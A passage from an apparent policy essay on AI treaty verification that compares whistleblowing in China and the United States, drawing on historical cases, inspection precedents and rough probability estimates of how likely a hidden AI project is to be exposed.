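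Public anger at Li's death forced the authorities to back down partly. Investigators from Beijing concluded in March 2020 that the reprimand was improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family. But Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who filmed in Wuhan's hospitals and streets, received a four-year prison sentence that December and another in 2025, after she had resumed reporting.

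An earlier case turned out better, at least for the public. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to Chinese broadcasters that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the health minister had admitted. The broadcasters ignored him, but the letter reached *Time* magazine, and within two weeks the minister had lost his job and the official count had risen sharply. The authorities detained Jiang the next year, after he criticised the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

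These doctors had advantages that an AI researcher would lack. An epidemic produces new patients every day in hospitals across a city, so other people can confirm a warning, and the government eventually needs the information. A report of a restricted experiment would be harder to confirm because the experiment produces only a file on a computer. The doctors' actions show that some people in China will tell friends or journalists about a danger, but writing to a foreign inspectorate about a state programme is harder.

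### What Chinese officials and scientists say about checking AI

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports human control of AI, tests that become stricter as the risk rises, and discussion of an international body under the UN. It also strongly emphasizes national sovereignty and does not mention foreign inspectors. No Chinese official appears to have said publicly how the government would treat a citizen who reported to them.

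In September 2024 in Venice, several Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for research into ways for states to check each other's claims about AI safety and large training runs. Their statement suggests independent audits, software records and security features on chips. It doesn't mention whistleblowers, perhaps because the signatories saw verification as a technical problem, or because the Chinese signatories could not safely have suggested whistleblowing.

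China accepts some inspection. It has admitted chemical weapons inspectors many times, and it supported a verification agreement for biological weapons that the United States rejected in 2001. But it has reason to distrust secret tips. In 1993 the United States claimed to know that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the United States refused to apologise. Chinese negotiators would probably want the inspectorate to compensate any country it wrongly accused, which seems fair.

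### What could protect someone who reports?

Treaty drafts already offer informants asylum. Most of the other remedies would work only if the government that might be cheating had agreed to them beforehand.

| Remedy | Must the government agree? | How it could undermine the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Yes | Escort them and watch whoever approaches |
| Routine private interviews | Yes | Leave the secret team off the staff list |
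| Channels that withstand surveillance | No | Block them, or look for people who use them |
| Asylum for informants and families | Not for the offer, but for a legal exit | Withhold passports or keep relatives at home |
| Citizens working as secret inspectors | Yes, for immunity from arrest | Fill the posts with its own agents |

Resident inspectors have lived in a closed society before. Under a 1987 treaty banning certain missiles, up to 30 Americans at a time lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk until 2001. The Soviet Union had kept the region closed to foreigners, and it accepted the inspectors under Mikhail Gorbachev, when the country was already opening up. The inspectors were there to check what left the factory. They needed permission to travel within 50 kilometres and could expect an escort, so they had little opportunity for the confidential contact that Pool wanted.

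Routine interviews solve part of this problem. If inspectors meet every employee alone for the same length of time, as Baker and colleagues propose, a meeting does not suggest that someone is an informant. The information an employee gives could still identify them if only a few people knew it. To protect the employee, the inspectorate could wait some months before acting or find a pretext, such as a satellite image, but a secret project would keep running in the meantime.

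An outside body could set up secure channels without asking anyone's permission, but even the CIA has failed to protect many of its informants in China. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them between 2010 and 2012. Former officials disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed them or China had hacked the system the informants used to send messages. An inspectorate with Chinese staff would have more trouble keeping secrets than the CIA, and an AI researcher would have less training than a spy. For many people, the safest channel would be a conversation during a trip abroad or after emigrating, which is another reason travel limits matter.

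Asylum is easy to offer to people who have already left their country. To help those who haven't, the treaty could require that AI staff and their immediate families hold valid passports and be allowed to use them. Inspectors could check this during interviews, and a government that began collecting passports would be visibly violating the treaty. China would probably object that foreign companies would hire its best researchers. It might accept a narrower promise, such as letting the inspectorate approve a fixed number of family exits each year without giving reasons.

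Szilard suggested that once disarmament had left America with no military secrets to protect, it could let other nations employ its citizens as plainclothes inspectors, with badges and immunity from arrest. To guard against subversion, the international commission would name a few of them at random each year for the FBI to watch. He proposed this for America, not for the Soviet Union. To adopt it, China would have to legalise something very close to what it now calls spying.

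### Unequal odds

Suppose the United States and China each hide a project of 500 people. In the United States, each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. In China, fear and surveillance cut this to 0.01 per cent, which is still about three times the Biopreparat figure. Both percentages are guesses, but they illustrate how the imbalance between the two countries depends on the size of the project.

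| People who know | Chance of a report, open society | Chance of a report, closed society |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.08% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A very large violation would be about equally likely to be exposed in either country, and a team of eight would probably escape notice in both. For projects between those sizes, the same clause would stop one country from cheating but barely constrain the other. Remedies that made Chinese researchers ten times as willing to report would raise the chance of exposure from 5 per cent to about 39 per cent, a large improvement that would still leave a wide gap between the two countries.

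American senators would certainly notice this imbalance, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of them. The case for accepting it is that most of it already exists. Journalists, Congress and former employees expose American secrets whether or not a treaty requires it, as Portnoy assumed in the missile plan. A government that intends to keep a treaty also loses little when cheating becomes harder for it. However, the United States would lose the option of a secret programme as insurance against Chinese cheating, and it would have to deal with many more mistaken reports than China would.

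Szilard's argument offers a better basis for a bargain than identical rules. He argued that each power had to convince the others of its honesty or they would leave the treaty, but that the powers could use different means. The United States could rely heavily on its citizens. China's citizens could reassure nobody, so China would have to offer more in other ways, such as resident inspectors in its data centres, a full register of its AI chips or more inspections at short notice. If China called this discrimination, the other powers could reply that it could have fewer inspectors whenever its researchers were free to talk to them.

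American intelligence could fill part of the gap. If it had a 60 per cent chance of finding the 500-person project, independently of any report, the chance of exposure would rise from 5 to 62 per cent. By Ikle's reasoning, China would then be deterred if its loss from being caught were more than about 0.6 times what it stood to gain, instead of 19 times. But intelligence would have to find the project about 99 per cent of the time to match the 99 per cent chance of exposure on the American side.

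It might come close to that for a large data centre, which needs a power supply and thousands of chips. It has a much worse record of finding people working in ordinary buildings. Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme since at least 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant and killed more than 60 people, but they learned how large the programme was only when Pasechnik told them. Five hundred researchers testing new training methods on small groups of chips would be at least as hard to find, and if each had a 0.01 per cent chance of coming forward, probably none would.
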